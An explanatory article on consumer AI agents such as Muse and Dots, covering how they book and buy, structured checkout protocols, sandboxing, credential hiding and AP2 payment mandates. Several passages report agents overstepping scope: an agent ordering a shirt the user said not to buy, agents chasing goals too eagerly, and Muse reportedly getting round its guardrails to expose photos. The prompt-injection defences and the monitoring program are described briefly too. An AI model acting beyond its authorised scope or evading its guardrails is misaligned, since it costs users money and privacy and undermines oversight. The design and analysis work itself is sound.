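# AI agents that book, buy and act for their users, and how they change the link between engagement and usefulness

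## From answering questions to carrying out tasks

A delegated agent is an AI system that carries out a task for a user, such as booking a restaurant, claiming a refund or buying a coat. It acts on websites, apps or accounts and makes some of the choices itself. Technology companies present such agents as the next step after chatbots, which answer questions and retrieve information but don't act for the user (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released an agent to a small group of paying users in January 2025. Agents reached the mass market in September 2026, when Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots.

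### One request, three systems

Suppose a user types "find me a coat under $150".

A chatbot replies with suggestions, which in ChatGPT can be product listings. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), in October 2026 the company added a folder for saving favourites and a button that shows a garment on the user's own photograph. All of this happens inside the conversation, but to buy something the user still has to open the shop's page, pick a size, type an address and pay.

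An agent can go further by opening the shop's website in its own browser, filtering by price and size, and putting one coat in the basket. It leaves the payment to the user, who checks the basket and either pays or closes the page at no charge.

Another agent continues through the checkout. With ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI's payment service for purchases in ChatGPT, the user sees the items, the total and the payment method, then completes the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Dots AI Agents Were A $100 Feature*. Meta likewise promises in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that its agent, Muse, will check with the user before making a purchase.

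A system that fills a shopping basket and one that pays for the order are both delegated agents. A chatbot that only answers questions is not, because it changes nothing outside the conversation. A subscription that sends the same coffee every month acts on an account, but it is not a delegated agent either, because a person has fixed every step in advance. An agent buying a coat may choose the shop, the coat and the colour.

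An agent's scope is the set of actions that the user has authorised for the task. In the coat request, the user asked the agent to "find" a coat, which permits a search but not a purchase, and it is unclear whether the $150 includes delivery. Reading shop pages is within scope on any interpretation. Filling a basket goes slightly beyond the literal request but is easy to undo. Paying needs separate permission, either through a setting that the user chose earlier or through an approval request, in which the agent pauses to ask the user to allow a particular action.

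The same product can end up in any of these roles, and the user does not always choose which. Panamericana's *¿Qué se sabe de Muse?* reports on one user's trial of Muse after its launch. Amazon blocked Muse from its shop, so the agent could only find links through a search engine, which is roughly what a chatbot does. At the retailer Target, the user had to type in her details herself because the site restricted automated clicks during payment.

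### Engagement and usefulness

Engagement is how much people use a product, and companies measure it in minutes, messages, sessions or days on which users return. Usefulness is what the user gains from a result, minus the money, time and effort spent getting it. The two can differ widely. Suppose a coat is worth $200 to a user and costs $140, and she values her time at $20 an hour.

| How the user gets the coat | Her time | Cost of that time | Usefulness |
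|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot suggests coats and she does the shopping | 45 minutes | $15 | $45 |
| An agent fills the basket and she checks it and pays | 15 minutes | $5 | $55 |
| An agent pays after she confirms | 3 minutes | $1 | $59 |

By minutes of use the chatbot comes first. By usefulness it comes last.

The paying agent's advantage is small, though. If it orders the wrong size, the user ends up without a coat and $19 worse off, after spending half an hour and $8 in postage on the return. Suppose she would always notice a wrong size in a basket but not on a quick confirmation screen. If *p* is the chance of a wrong order, the paying agent is worth 59 − 78*p* dollars to her on average, compared with a steady 55 for the basket-filler. The paying agent is worth more only if *p* is below about 0.05, or one wrong order in twenty. Different figures would change that threshold, but saving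 a few minutes can rarely make up for many mistakes.

People also use "engagement" to mean two things that should be separated, session length (how long a visit lasts) and rate of return (how often the person comes back). Someone might spend 45 minutes shopping for a coat and never open the app again, while a user who delegates a three-minute errand every weekday spends only fifteen minutes a week in the app but returns five times. Delegation shortens sessions almost by definition, but it may well raise the rate of return, since a user whose first errand went well has a reason to bring a second.

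The headline figures for ChatGPT measure how many people return to it, not how long they spend on it. OpenAI reported one billion monthly users in June 2026 and now reports more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). The weekly count is stricter, since a person who opens the app once a month is left out of most weeks. Both figures count a user who chats for an hour the same as one who glances at a finished booking.

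Agents complicate even this count because they can start the contact themselves. A proactive action is something an agent does or suggests without a request from the user. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes a Dot (each user's agent is a Dot) that notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The example is an advertisement for the feature, not a measured result, but in it the user would gain $300 for perhaps a minute of attention. Her visit to approve the refund would count as a return, although the product prompted it. Engagement here covers only the person's use of the product, so it excludes any time the Dot spent watching prices on its own computer.

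### The 1990s dispute

The argument over whether software should act for people or help them act is much older than language models. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, championed software agents, while Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his term for interfaces in which users work on objects on the screen and see the effect at once. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, call this exchange canonical in their field and define the agents under debate as intermediaries that invoke a computer's commands on the user's behalf.

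Maes argued that software was growing more complex. Ordinary people had more and more to do on computers and little training for it, so they would have to hand some of the work to programs that learned their habits. Shneiderman objected that people want to understand and predict what a machine does, and that a program acting out of sight weakens their control and makes it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. For buying the coat, he would favour a better shop page, with sliders for price and size that change the display as the user moves them, while she would favour a program that already knows the user's size and taste.

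Shneiderman's approach prevailed for the next two decades. Direct manipulation has been the dominant way of using computers since graphical interfaces appeared, as Shome and colleagues note. Early assistants such as Microsoft's Clippy, which used fixed rules to guess the user's intention, annoyed people and went largely unused. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa followed in the 2010s. Large language models revived Maes's programme in the 2020s, when they became good enough to turn a stated goal into a series of commands for a web browser.

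### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released Operator in January 2025 as a limited preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month. Its model interpreted screenshots, moved a mouse pointer and typed. It was supposed to ask for approval before submitting an order or sending an email, and it handed control back to the user when it got stuck or needed a password. Futurism objected that this undercut the premise of an assistant that acts for you, and compared the experience to supervising a grandparent on Facebook. The complaint is fair but incomplete, because the approval step also restores the control Shneiderman demanded, at the points where a mistake would do the most harm.

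Shome and colleagues watched 31 people use two commercial agents, Operator and Manus, on tasks that matched the way companies advertise such products. The participants were generally impressed and mostly got the tasks done. But they also encountered agents that presumed trust they hadn't earned, didn't suit the way participants liked to work, and produced an overwhelming amount of text. The researchers had chosen simple, achievable tasks, so the successes are weak evidence that agents can handle harder errands. The complaints carry more weight because the problems arose even on easy tasks. Any measure of an agent's usefulness should subtract the time users spend reading its running commentary from the time it saves them.

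ChatGPT agent replaced Operator in July 2025. It combined Operator's browser with deep research, a ChatGPT feature that writes long answers from many web pages. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), this was partly because many of the requests people made to Operator were better suited to deep research, so users often wanted answers rather than actions. The new agent asked permission before purchases, required the user to watch while it sent emails, and refused bank transfers.

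It was also far cheaper to try. BGR's *Demand For ChatGPT Agent Is So High* gives the entry price as the $20 a month of a ChatGPT Plus subscription. However, OpenAI limited Pro subscribers to 400 messages a month and other paying users to 40, with more available for extra credits. ChatGPT Work followed a year later, in July 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes it as an agent for longer tasks that can run on a schedule or watch for changes.

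### Muse and Dots

Operator and ChatGPT agent waited for an instruction, did the job and stopped, unless the user had set the task to repeat. Muse and Dots are meant to keep running. Both remember the user's preferences, continue working after the user closes the app, and come back with a result, a suggestion or a request for approval.

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026 and has added countries quickly since October. Muse reached Japan on 23 October, according to AiSeek's *Meta Launches AI Agent 'Muse' in Japan* (2026). It has also launched in Mexico, according to UA.News' *Meta launches Muse AI agent in Mexico*. Australia and the United Kingdom followed in November, and Brazil on 3 December, according to Exame's *Muse, IA da Meta que faz compras pelo WhatsApp, chega ao Brasil* (2026). In talks with Meta before the British launch, the data protection authority obtained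 a commitment to voluntary monitoring and reporting, and the competition authority obtained changes to the terms and conditions, according to The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026). Adults in these countries can use Muse free for what Meta calls most of their needs, and the paid plans cost $20 or $100 a month at the American launch, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

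OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September. A personal account needed ChatGPT Pro, which starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*), and Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK had no access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026, *Dots opens up*) that the feature needs a great deal of computing and that a small release would show how people really use it. Tests with some Plus subscribers began in November. Since 2 December, adults in OpenAI's supported markets, now including those European countries, have been able to use Dots with ChatGPT Plus at $20 a month or with a Pro or business plan. The company has not said whether people without a subscription will get access.

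Payment has not spread as far as the agents have. Mediasat reports that ChatGPT Wallet is open only to Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States, so a subscriber in Berlin can send a Dot to look for the coat but cannot yet pay for it through Wallet. In other respects, Dots now need less from their users. With the December release, OpenAI reduced how often a Dot asks again about actions the user has already allowed, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、「Dots」をChatGPT Plusに拡大 作業の進捗を確認できる新画面も* (2026).

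Meta also promotes its agent, Muse, as a way to save time. In an essay that Ortutay quotes, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised that a personal agent "will free up time for the things you enjoy". Meta grew rich by charging advertisers to reach people while they spent time in its apps. *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026) calls it the world's largest behavioural advertising business. Muse carries no advertising so far. If it cuts 45 minutes of looking at coats to three, companies lose 42 minutes in which they could have shown the user things. A product that saves its user time therefore gives up some of the attention that companies have used to measure and fund consumer software. It is not yet clear what they will measure and charge for instead, or whether that will reward an agent for finding the right coat.

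## How an agent carries out a booking or a purchase

A language model takes in text and images and produces text, so it cannot press a button on a website by itself. A delegated agent adds a second program, called a harness, that shows the model the website or account and turns the model's reply into a click, typing or a message to another computer. The harness then shows the model an updated view, and the cycle repeats. This is called the observe-and-act loop. A booking that takes a person a few minutes can take an agent dozens of turns.

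### A table for four

Suppose a user types "book us a table for four on Friday, around 7.30, near the theatre, one of us is vegetarian".

The model first turns the user's message into conditions it can check. Along with the message, the harness gives it the date, a list of available tools and whatever the agent has stored about the user. Muse, for instance, can remember friends' dietary restrictions, according to Meta (2026). The conditions might be four people, Friday 11 December, a start between 7 and 8, at most ten minutes' walk from the theatre, and several vegetarian main courses. Some of these are guesses, since the user never gave a walking distance and the town may have more than one theatre.

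A mistake at this step is hard to catch later, because the agent then checks each page against its list, not against what the user meant. Google DeepMind (2026) monitors agents for problems such as unintended data deletion, and most of the events it flagged involved no hostile intent. Often the agent had misunderstood the request or pursued the goal too eagerly. These events suggest which mistakes to expect, but not how often bookings go wrong, because they were not failed bookings.

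The model writes a plan from the conditions: find restaurants near the theatre, read their menus, look for free tables, fill in a form and, if the restaurant requires a deposit, check with the user. It can also split the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* gives the example of a Dot that fills carts at several food delivery services, adds estimated taxes and a tip to each, and sends the user the comparison. Plans mostly fail because the model writes them before it has seen the websites. The best restaurant may take bookings only by telephone, or its site may require an account. The model therefore has to revise the plan as it reads the pages.

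According to OpenAI, ChatGPT agent takes screenshots of its browser window to observe a page. The model then locates the buttons and boxes in the image. The agent also had a second browser that fetched pages as plain text, which Isa Fulford, one of the agent's developers, called very fast in an interview for Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Text is enough for a menu, but a booking calendar may show free tables only by colour, and then the agent needs the screenshot. Problems at this point are usually mundane, such as a cookie notice that covers the form, later times that lie below the edge of the window, or a greyed-out 7.30 slot that looks available.

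The model then uses the latest view of the screen, the conditions and a record of earlier steps to choose a single command, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. The click can miss if the page shifts while loading. A worse failure is clicking accurately on the wrong option. If the 7.30 table is gone and the agent books one for 9.15, that looks more like success than having no table, but the user may not want it.

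After each action, the harness supplies a new view, and the model compares it with what should have happened. Booking forms sometimes reset the party size to two when the date changes, so an agent that picks the date last and doesn't look again can book a table that is too small. Suppose a booking takes 20 actions and each has a 2% chance of going wrong. Without checking, the booking succeeds about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰). If the agent notices and repairs four errors out of five, the chance of a lasting error falls to 0.4% per action, and the booking succeeds about 92% of the time (0.996²⁰). These figures are invented, and real errors tend to cluster on awkward websites, but the example shows how much checking after each action can improve the success rate.

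When a check fails, the agent can go back, reload the page, try another restaurant or ask the user. ChatGPT agent, like Operator, hands control to the user for logins, and according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* it takes no screenshots while they type a password. Afterwards it tries to continue from where it stopped, but it sometimes has to restart the run or ask the user again.

Recovering from an error is riskiest at the last click. If the page freezes after the agent clicks "Confirm", it may not show whether the restaurant has the booking. Clicking again may reserve two tables, and giving up may leave the user with a table she doesn't know about. The agent should first look for a confirmation email, which requires access to her inbox.

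Finally, the agent uses the last page or the email to write the user a message with the restaurant, the time, a reference number and the cancellation terms. The usual mistake at this step is to treat "we have received your request" as a confirmed booking, and a user who never saw the page can't spot the error from the message. Meta gives Muse users a complete record of what the agent has done and plans to do, which they can read to find such mistakes.

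### Pages for people and interfaces for programs

So far the agent has worked on pages made for people. Search Engine Journal's *Meta Published 2 Documents About Muse And Only One Mentions Attacks* calls this "the hardest available version of the job", because the agent has to guess at a layout meant for human eyes. The advantage is that the restaurant doesn't have to help, so an agent can at least attempt anything that a person can book in a browser.

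The alternative is a structured interface, through which programs exchange labelled data instead of pictures. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), developed by the AI company Anthropic, is an open standard for connecting agents to other systems (Biometric Update, *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*). Under MCP, a service publishes a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it accepts. The harness shows this list to the model. The model replies with the name of a tool and values for its inputs, rather than a point on the screen. The harness then sends the call, and the service returns data. A restaurant could offer a tool that takes a date, a time and a number of people and returns the free tables, so the model would not have to deal with cookie notices or interpret the colours on a calendar.

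MCP specifies how to call a tool, but not which tools a shop should offer or what to name them. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) adds a common set of operations for carts and checkouts. UCP's *Checkout MCP* (2026) maps each checkout operation to one MCP tool, so an agent can use the same calls at any shop that follows the specification. Every request must include a link to the agent's profile, which the two sides use to work out which functions they both support.

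Shopify, whose software runs online shops for other businesses, has put UCP into practice. Its *Carts and checkout for agents* describes the calls an agent would make to buy the coat under $150. The agent first calls `create_cart`, naming the coat, and receives an estimated total. It can do this without identifying itself. It then calls `create_checkout` with the cart's number, which requires a valid access token or a signed request. The shop returns a status and messages. If the status is "incomplete", perhaps because an address is missing, the agent supplies the missing information with `update_checkout`.

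At this stage the reply also contains a link to the shop's own checkout page, already filled in. Shopify recommends that the agent send the user there to finish the purchase. Some eligible agents can complete the order themselves, using payment permissions the user granted beforehand. Either way, the shop remains the seller and can request the user's attention through the status "requires escalation".

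The structured route also handles the frozen page better. UCP requires an idempotency key, a unique code, on every request to complete or cancel a checkout. If the agent gets no response, it can resend the request with the same code, and the shop can recognise the repeat and avoid placing a second order. A "Confirm" button designed for people may have similar protection, but an agent can't tell that from a screenshot.

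Structured calls can cause mistakes of their own. Shopify's `update_cart` replaces the whole cart with what the agent sends. If an agent tries to change the size of a coat by sending only the coat, it deletes the scarf the user added earlier. A person clicking on the page would be unlikely to make that mistake.

### WebMCP at the checkout

Calls of this kind go from one server to another, and the user doesn't watch them. WebMCP puts similar tools inside the web page, for an agent that is already working in the user's browser. On Shopify's checkout page, three of them do most of the work:

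- `get_checkout` reads the current state of the purchase, or the receipt once the order has gone through.
- `update_checkout` changes contact details, delivery, discount codes and payment.
- `complete_checkout` places the order after the user has confirmed it.

The user sees each change appear on the page as the agent makes it. If the bank asks for an extra security check, she completes it in the same tab and the agent reads the checkout again. The agent can't use `update_checkout` to add or remove goods, and it has no tool to cancel the checkout. Shopify doesn't offer the tools in some cases, including business-to-business orders and checkouts inside another company's app.

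| | Clicking through the page | Checkout MCP | Checkout WebMCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | A screenshot or the page's text | Labelled data about the purchase | The same kind of data |
| Where the agent runs | In any browser | On its provider's server | In the user's browser, at the checkout |
| What it can do | Attempt whatever a person could | Create, read, change, complete or cancel a checkout | Read, change or complete the open checkout |
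| How the user takes over | She takes control of the browser | She follows a link to the shop | She acts on the page in front of her |

According to Shopify's *Web MCP tools*, a WebMCP call returns nothing if the browser leaves the page before the result arrives, and the available tools change from page to page. An agent that receives an empty reply from `complete_checkout` should therefore check the state of the checkout before trying again, since the order may already exist.

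Separate tools let an agent search the catalogue, edit the cart and look up the shop's policies at earlier stages of shopping. Shopify has switched these on for every shop that uses its standard page templates, so the owners don't have to do anything. Far fewer users can benefit, because the tools rely on WebMCP, which Shopify describes as an emerging standard that works only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome, and only through a trial of the unfinished feature. Shopify recommends the server route unless the agent has to run in the user's browser.

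If buying the coat takes four structured tool calls instead of 20 clicks, and each call still has a 2% chance of going wrong, the agent succeeds 92% of the time without catching any errors. The clicking agent needed careful checks to do as well. Structured calls remove the errors of reading and clicking, but they don't make the agent better at the first step, understanding the request, so a valid call can still order a medium for someone who wears a large. They also work only where the seller supports them. An agent can't use Shopify's tools to book a table at a restaurant that offers only a web form.

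So the agents on sale combine the two routes. In 2025, ChatGPT agent could collect information through both connected apps and its browsers, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer*. Dots connect to more than 4,000 apps through plugins and have a browser for everything else. Meta worked with the companies that run each service to build connectors for Muse, and wrote detailed instructions, which it calls skills, on how to use them. Muse can also write its own connector when a service has a suitable interface.

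### The computer in the cloud

What an agent can reach depends on where it runs. An agent in the user's own browser can use the accounts she is already signed in to, but only while her computer is on. OpenAI launched its own browser for this purpose, Atlas, in October 2025 and shut it down on 9 August 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. Google and Anthropic put their agents into Chrome instead.

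Muse and Dots run on virtual machines, which are simulated computers with their own operating systems, files and programs. A data centre can run many of them side by side without letting one read another's data. Dots cannot access the user's laptop unless she connects it. ChatGPT Work's access to files can be confusing because it depends on the version. According to an OpenAI statement quoted by Willison (2026), Work runs in the cloud on the web and on phones, while the desktop version can also use local files with permission. At launch, conversations from the cloud did not appear in the desktop version. Someone who asked for a train booking on her phone could not assume that the agent would find the itinerary saved on her laptop.

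Meta has described its design in more detail than OpenAI. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) explains that Meta divided each user's virtual machine into two parts. One part, a sealed area called the runtime cell, holds the harness, the user's working files and all the programs that Muse runs. Web pages and emails arrive there, and Meta assumes that some will be hostile. A program that gains full control of the cell still has only the rights of an ordinary user on the machine around it. The real passwords and the safety software are outside the cell. One safety program checks what passes between Muse and its language model for signs of attack.

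Another is the Sentinel, which controls everything that Muse sends to the internet. When Muse tries to submit the booking form, the Sentinel looks for a policy that already authorises the action, according to SiliconANGLE. It can then let the request through, block it or ask the user, as Axios describes. Muse can't override the decision. Muse reads untrusted pages but doesn't grant permission, so if a page misleads the model into making a payment, the payment still needs approval from the Sentinel, which is a separate program.

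It offers less protection against ordinary mistakes. A policy that allows bookings on a restaurant's website would also allow a booking for the wrong Friday.

### Using a password without seeing it

An agent that books and buys needs access to the user's accounts, but giving it passwords as text would be dangerous because the model might repeat one in a message or type it into a fake login page. According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, Muse has a separate program that keeps the real passwords and access tokens in storage the model can't read. Muse puts a meaningless substitute into its request, and the real value replaces it only as the request leaves the machine. A hostile page that gets the model to reveal everything it knows therefore gets only the substitute. Meta similarly protects card details with a one-time card number for each approved purchase.

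The same goes for passwords that the user types into Muse's browser herself. The agent can then sign in again later without her, unlike ChatGPT agent, which only stops viewing the browser while the user signs in. Dots also use saved passwords, which OpenAI says it does not expose to the model. Ortiz reports that since December they have been able to sign in through ChatGPT's own password manager or 1Password.

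Even if the password is hidden from the agent, once the agent has signed in it can do whatever the website allows a signed-in user to do, and the site may not detect that a program is acting. Search Engine Journal points out that Muse's visits appear to websites as the user's own activity, which Meta disclosed in its engineering post but not in its consumer announcement. In ChatGPT agent, cookies (small files that keep a browser signed in) persist from one session to the next, so the access lasts until the user signs out or clears them. This matters much more for an email account, which can be used to reset most of a person's other passwords, than for a restaurant account.

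Meta employees who tested Muse up to the week of launch gave Reuters mixed accounts, which AI Central summarises. One let the agent handle itineraries and ground transport for a three-week honeymoon in Indonesia. Others reported that it got around its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos, that websites or services kept logging them out, and that monitoring tasks switched off without explanation. These few accounts don't show how common such failures are, but the reported exposure of photos counts seriously against a design that relies on separation. IT Brew's *AI agents with access to internal systems are a security concern* reports that news of a previously unknown security flaw in Muse emerged on 21 September, less than two weeks after launch, and that Meta has since fixed it. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and presents the design as a way to make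 them rarer and less harmful.

Meta can also access data from the virtual machine. Muse sends some data out of it whenever it queries the language model, and Meta can use those queries unless the user opts out. In the launch version, company policy restricts what employees can see, but no encryption prevents them from looking. Meta has announced a Confidential VM for later in 2026, with a key that only the user would hold.

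### When the user closes the app

Muse and Dots can keep working after the user closes the app because they run on a computer in the cloud, and the app only connects the user to it. The language model retains nothing between calls, so the harness has to store the request, the plan, the steps taken so far and any files.

If every restaurant near the theatre is full on Friday, the agent can save a job to check again each hour. A timer starts the job, the harness gives the model the saved request and notes, and the model checks the booking pages. If nothing has changed, it stops until the next hour. If a table has come free, the agent books it or asks the user, depending on what she has allowed. Muse's machine can hold scheduled jobs like this and run several sub-agents at once, each on its own part of a task.

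A task that involves waiting has problems that a ten-minute errand doesn't. The website may sign the agent out, as Muse's testers found. The user may have made other plans and forgotten the request. If the agent has to ask before it books, the free table may be gone by the time she looks at her phone. An agent that can book without asking will get more tables, including more that she no longer wants. Dots have an activity view, new in December, where the user can watch, stop or redirect background tasks, but she has to remember to open it.

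OpenAI also lets Dots work when they have no task. A Dot then looks through connected apps for something useful, which the company calls proactive research. The Indian Express reports that a Dot has read-only access in this mode, so it can't send messages, change anything in an app or control the browser or computer on its own. It could suggest requesting the television refund, or booking a table because the calendar shows a free Friday, but it couldn't do either itself.

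The restriction makes sense because the agent has no request to check its actions against. With it in place, a bad guess means only that the user glances at an unwanted suggestion. The mode still isn't harmless, because the agent reads private messages and files to find its suggestions. But the suggestions can be valuable. Ortiz, who had rarely found an agent useful, set up a Dot on a whim and, without asking for anything, began receiving observations that she says amazed her.

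OpenAI meters Dots differently from how a chat product would be metered. Work towards a goal counts towards a subscriber's usage limits, but conversations with a Dot don't, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching*. A user can therefore discuss restaurants with a Dot for an hour without using any of her allowance, but may use a lot of it by sending one message that leaves the Dot checking for a free table until Friday.

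## How a user gives, limits and withdraws authority

A Dot that watches for a free restaurant table until Friday relies on separate permissions that the user gives at different times, and none of them implies the others. She connected her email and calendar when she set the agent up, perhaps months ago. On Monday, she asked it to find a table. If the restaurant requires a deposit, she may have to approve it on Thursday.

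### Connecting, asking and approving

Many services let a user connect an agent to an account through OAuth, a standard that gives a program access without giving it the user's password. The service issues an access token, a string of characters that the program presents with its requests. The token shows that the program may use the account but contains nothing about the current task. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, points out that a token the user approved weeks ago may still permit a checkout today, even if today's instruction is only to search.

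A user sets the agent's scope by authorising a task, such as "Find a coat under $150". This instruction usually stays with the agent's provider, so the shop and the bank can't see it. Approving a payment gives the agent narrower authority, which covers one order at one price and doesn't extend to the delivery insurance offered on the next page.

Companies have a reason to merge the three, because a single "allow" button at setup is convenient and constant requests lead to approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests without reading them. But the broader the permission, the more actions it covers that the user never thought about.

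Suppose a user types "organise a birthday dinner for Maya, eight people". The agent reads her calendar to find a free evening and searches old emails for the guests' diets. It writes to seven friends, opens an account with a restaurant, and accepts a cancellation fee of $25 a head. Every step serves the request, but she expected the agent only to book a table. She will now owe $200 if the dinner falls through, and the restaurant knows that one of her friends has coeliac disease. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, gives a simpler example, in which an agent told to "book a good hotel in New York" could choose one that costs far more than the user expected.

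PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Now Shop and Pay; Regulators Race to Catch Up* (2026) summarises an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin of whether an agent's click on "I agree" legally binds its user. The firm suggests that shops either test for a human visitor or require users to explicitly authorise their agents to accept terms. It also warns that an agent could sign its user up for a recurring charge. Users can avoid much of this risk by telling the agent which steps it may take, for example "suggest three restaurants and two dates, but don't write to anyone or book".

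### The Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets shops and payment companies check what a user has authorized an agent to do. Google announced it in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops sign-in standards. Its basic unit is the mandate, a signed digital record of what an agent may buy or pay, and within what limits. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the cryptographic signature. Others can check it with a matching public key, and the check fails if the record has been changed since it was signed.

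Google's Agent Payments Protocol launched with three mandates. An intent mandate recorded what the user wanted, a cart mandate listed the exact goods and price, and a payment mandate authorised the payment. Constellation Research's *Google's Agent Payments Protocol fleshes out AI agent commerce* describes a purchase with the user present as starting with an intent mandate and ending with a cart mandate. The shop generated the cart mandate and the user signed it, typically on her own device. If she would be absent, she signed a detailed intent mandate beforehand.

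LaMontagne's *AI Agents Want to Shop for You* still uses those names, but the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has replaced them. It has two mandates. The checkout mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the shop, and the payment mandate covers the payment and goes to the companies that handle the card. Each can be open or closed. An open mandate sets limits for an order that doesn't exist yet, and a closed one covers a single finished order.

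Suppose the user is present and the agent has found a coat for $140. The purchase then runs as follows:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a statement of the order with the coat, its price and the total.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to what AP2 calls a trusted surface, an approval screen that runs on ordinary code with no language model.
3. The user checks the order on that screen and approves it, for example with a fingerprint. The screen then signs both closed mandates on her behalf.
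4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, the company that supplies her payment details. That company checks the mandate and returns a payment token for this order.
5. The agent gives the shop the token and the checkout mandate. The shop compares the mandate with the order it signed and starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to the order. The processor and the shop each return a signed receipt.

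Both closed mandates contain a hash of the order, a short code computed from its contents. If anyone alters the size or the price, the code no longer matches, so no one can use an approval for a $140 coat to buy a $400 one.

The approval screen must not use language models because AP2 treats every agent as a possible attacker. Its designers assume that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text on a page or in a message for an instruction. If the agent drew the screen, a hostile page might get it to show the user one order and obtain a signature for another.

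Now suppose the coat costs $180 and the user wants it only if the price drops below $150. The agent repeats the task to her, and she approves an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate. These name the shop, the coat and the highest price she will pay. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them. She closes the app. When the price drops, the shop signs the order, and the agent signs the closed mandates with its key and sends them with the open ones. The shop checks the goods against the limits, and the credential provider checks the amount and the payee. If the shop isn't sure what she wanted, it can require her to come back and approve the final order.

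| Mandate | Nearest earlier name | Who signs | What it proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Intent | The approval screen, for the user | She allowed these products from these shops |
| Open payment | Intent | The approval screen, for the user | She allowed payments within these limits |
| Closed checkout | Cart | The approval screen if she is present, the agent if not | The agent may place this exact order |
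| Closed payment | Payment | The approval screen if she is present, the agent if not | The agent may pay this amount for this order |

AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* allows the signature for the user to come either from the user's own key or, if shops and payment companies trust the agent's provider, from a key that belongs to that provider. The second option is easier to set up but gives weaker proof, because the provider's own signature is hardly independent evidence if the user later claims that the screen showed her something else.

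The limits can also be narrower than the request. Version 0.2 defines only one limit on goods, a list of acceptable products by identification number, so a request for "a coat under $150" has to be narrowed to particular coats before the user leaves. The documentation's sample mandate is safe but leaves the agent very little to choose. It covers one gold sneaker in a women's size 9, from one shop, for at most $200, and expires after an hour.

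The agent also drafts the limits. If it reads "find" as "buy", it will draft a mandate to buy, and only the user can catch the mistake, by checking the approval screen carefully. A valid mandate proves that she approved certain limits and that the order fits them, but not that the limits match what she meant.

### One-time cards and spending caps

A tokenised card replaces the real card number with a substitute, and the companies behind the card can restrict where the substitute works. LaMontagne reports that Visa and Mastercard both offer such credentials for agents. A one-time card works for a single purchase, so thieves who later steal the shop's records get a number that no longer works. Muse's one-time cards come from Link, a checkout service by the payment company Stripe, according to The Paypers.

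A one-time card does nothing about the first purchase, though. If Muse orders the wrong coat, the card pays for the wrong coat.

A spending cap limits how much money the agent can lose, but it doesn't help the agent choose well. Suppose the user sets a cap of $150 and the agent finds a coat for $140 plus $12 for delivery. AP2 applies the cap to the final amount, so the $152 payment fails and the agent has to go back to the user. This settles the earlier question of whether "under $150" included delivery, although the user may have meant the price of the coat alone.

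Repeated purchases need a limit on the total as well as on each payment. AP2 lets a user authorise up to twelve monthly payments. With a cap of $150 on each, the agent could spend $1,800 in a year. A total budget of $1,000 would allow six payments of $150 and block the seventh, which would bring the sum to $1,050. This works only if someone keeps a running total. Companies also have to interpret the caps in the same unit. The documentation defines the cap on a single payment in cents, but one of its examples reads 100.50, which looks like dollars. If one company read the field as cents and another as dollars, their caps would differ by a factor of a hundred.

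Purchase protection applies after the user has paid. According to Meta, Muse is the first agent covered by Link's protections, which include damaged or lost items, price drops, free returns, and guaranteed returns on eligible purchases. Orders that the user never authorised are not on the list. That may not matter for a coat, which the user can send back, but it matters a great deal for a concert ticket that the shop won't refund.

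### The shirt that nobody asked the agent to buy

In an article that Fortune republished in August 2026, Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway.

The user disputes the charge. The retailer has an order placed from her account with a valid access token, the agent's provider has her instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a charge for the right amount. All three records can be accurate, but nothing in them connects the charge to the task. The retailer never received the instruction, so it had no reason to refuse the order. The provider can show the instruction, but the payment service can't tell whether it belongs to this order or to a different conversation about shirts.

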